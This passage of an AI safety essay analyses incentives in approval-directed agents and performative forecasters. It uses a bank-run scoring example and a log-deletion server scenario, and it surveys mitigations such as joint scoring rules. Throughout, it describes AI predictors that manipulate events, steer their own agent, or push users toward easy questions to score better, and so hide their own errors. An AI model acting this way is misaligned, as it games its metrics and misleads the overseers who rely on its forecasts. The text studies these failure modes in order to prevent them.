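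The two tests disagree because they hold different things fixed. The control-incentive test takes Arthur's score as given and checks whether events after his decision can change it. They can't, so he gains nothing by pressuring the overseer afterwards. Kenton's test lets a change in the world affect the ratings and, through them, the predictor. It can therefore detect that he is choosing commands for their effects, even though those effects never reach his score.

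The closest example to an approval-directed agent in Kenton and colleagues' paper is an actor-critic system. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. If we replace the reward with a rating, the critic is an approval predictor and the actor is Arthur's rule. Kenton and colleagues find that these are two agents with different objectives. The critic changes its predictions when the effects of actions change, but only to make them accurate. The actor follows the predictions, so it would not respond to a change in the effects if the predictions stayed the same. When they redraw the two as one system, the combined system has an instrumental control incentive on both the state of the world and the reward.

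According to the paper, Christiano raised a problem with this kind of analysis in 2019. A reasonable-looking diagram that treated the critic as the only agent implied that an actor-critic system wasn't trying to influence the world or its reward. Kenton and colleagues agree that this implication is wrong. Their answer supports both views of the approval-directed agent, one about its predictor and the other about the whole agent, which is the only one of the two that can take actions such as deleting files.

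### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Even a predictor with no rule for selecting actions may affect the world if people act on its predictions. In 2019, Abram Demski wrote a story about a company building a general prediction machine, the Predict-O-Matic. An intern points out that people will respond to its answers. Several different predictions might each come true if the machine makes them, so it has to pick one somehow, and its pick determines what happens.

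In the comments collected in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reader of Karnofsky's post notes a similar ambiguity in tools, asking whether a tool should predict what happens if people carry out a plan or what happens if the tool recommends it. The two outcomes can differ because people may ignore the recommendation or be influenced by it in some other way.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considers a machine that includes something called the Predict-O-Matic in its model of the world but doesn't treat it as special. Such a machine might never deliberately choose which prediction to make come true. Whether it steers events anyway depends largely on how its designers reward it.

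Designers can reward a forecaster with a proper scoring rule, which gives it the highest expected score for reporting the probabilities it believes. This normally works only if the forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes it can't, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

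Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without it. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system announces a probability *p*, the real probability becomes:

> *f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

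An announcement of 10, 60 or 90 percent makes itself exactly true. These are the honest forecasts. A common proper scoring rule, the quadratic rule, gives the following expected scores:

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

Announcing a 100 percent chance of a bank run earns the highest score, so a forecaster that maximizes its score announces that and makes a run almost certain. Announcing 10 percent would have been honest and much better for the bank. Although nobody gave the forecaster a preference about banks, it selects a run because an almost certain event is easy to score well on.

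Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem extends beyond one formula. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that keep the error arbitrarily small, but these rules give the forecaster a vastly stronger incentive to be accurate at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In their simplified simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposed a simple class of rules for yes-or-no forecasts that discourages it.

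The trouble comes from giving the forecaster credit for changing the event. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider training that treats the event's probability as fixed when adjusting the forecast. If the system first forecasts 50 percent, the real chance becomes 47.6 percent. Training moves the next forecast to 47.6 percent, which lowers the real chance a little more, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10 percent. If the system starts at 70 percent, the real chance becomes 71.8 percent, and the forecasts climb to 90 percent.

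Both sequences end in an honest forecast. The forecast still affects the bank, and whether the system started at 50 or 70 matters a great deal to the depositors. But training never involves comparing the two futures and picking the one that scores better. A system can therefore influence events just by forecasting, but it needs something more, such as a reward for the combined result, to select among them.

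### A predictor that steers its own agent

An approval predictor is in a similar position because its predictions determine which action the agent takes. If the overseer rates only that action, the predictor can improve its accuracy by steering the agent toward actions with predictable ratings.

On the server, the hindsight rating for compressing the logs is always 6, so a predictor can get it exactly right. Deletion is rated 10 with 98 percent probability and −100 otherwise, so even the best prediction, 7.8, has an average squared error of about 237. A predictor that minimized its error on the actions the agent took would rate deletion below 6. The agent would then always compress the logs, and the predictor's measured error would be 0. Nobody would discover that it had underrated deletion, because the agent would never delete anything.

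This predictor has started to select actions, and it selects them for predictability instead of approval. The result is harmless here because compressing is nearly as good, but it would be worse if the most predictable action were shutting the server down.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proves a general version of this result for an expert that predicts what would follow from each available action. An expert rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to manipulate the decision maker toward more predictable actions, so the decision maker can't reliably choose the action they prefer. Hudson's solution is to have several experts compete in a zero-sum game. A more predictable action helps them all equally, so none of them gains by steering the decision maker toward it. In a toy environment, training on this objective made predictions more accurate and improved decisions, and it could remove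 manipulation that the system had already learned.

Forecasters could make their work easier in other ways. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists manipulating users into asking easy, useless questions, and simplifying or controlling the part of the world the questions are about. These strategies require a forecaster that can trace how its answers affect people and does better when the questions get easier.

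In each update, ordinary supervised learning compares a prediction with a rating and takes the rating as given, so it doesn't reward the predictor for steering. But developers also choose between finished models. If they test 20 approval predictors on separate servers and keep the one with the lowest error, the winner may have happened to underrate deletion and so never had to predict a difficult rating. Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect when selection among myopic learners favored those that had improved their own later conditions. To avoid this effect, developers can test every predictor on the same set of commands, chosen without looking at any of the predictions.
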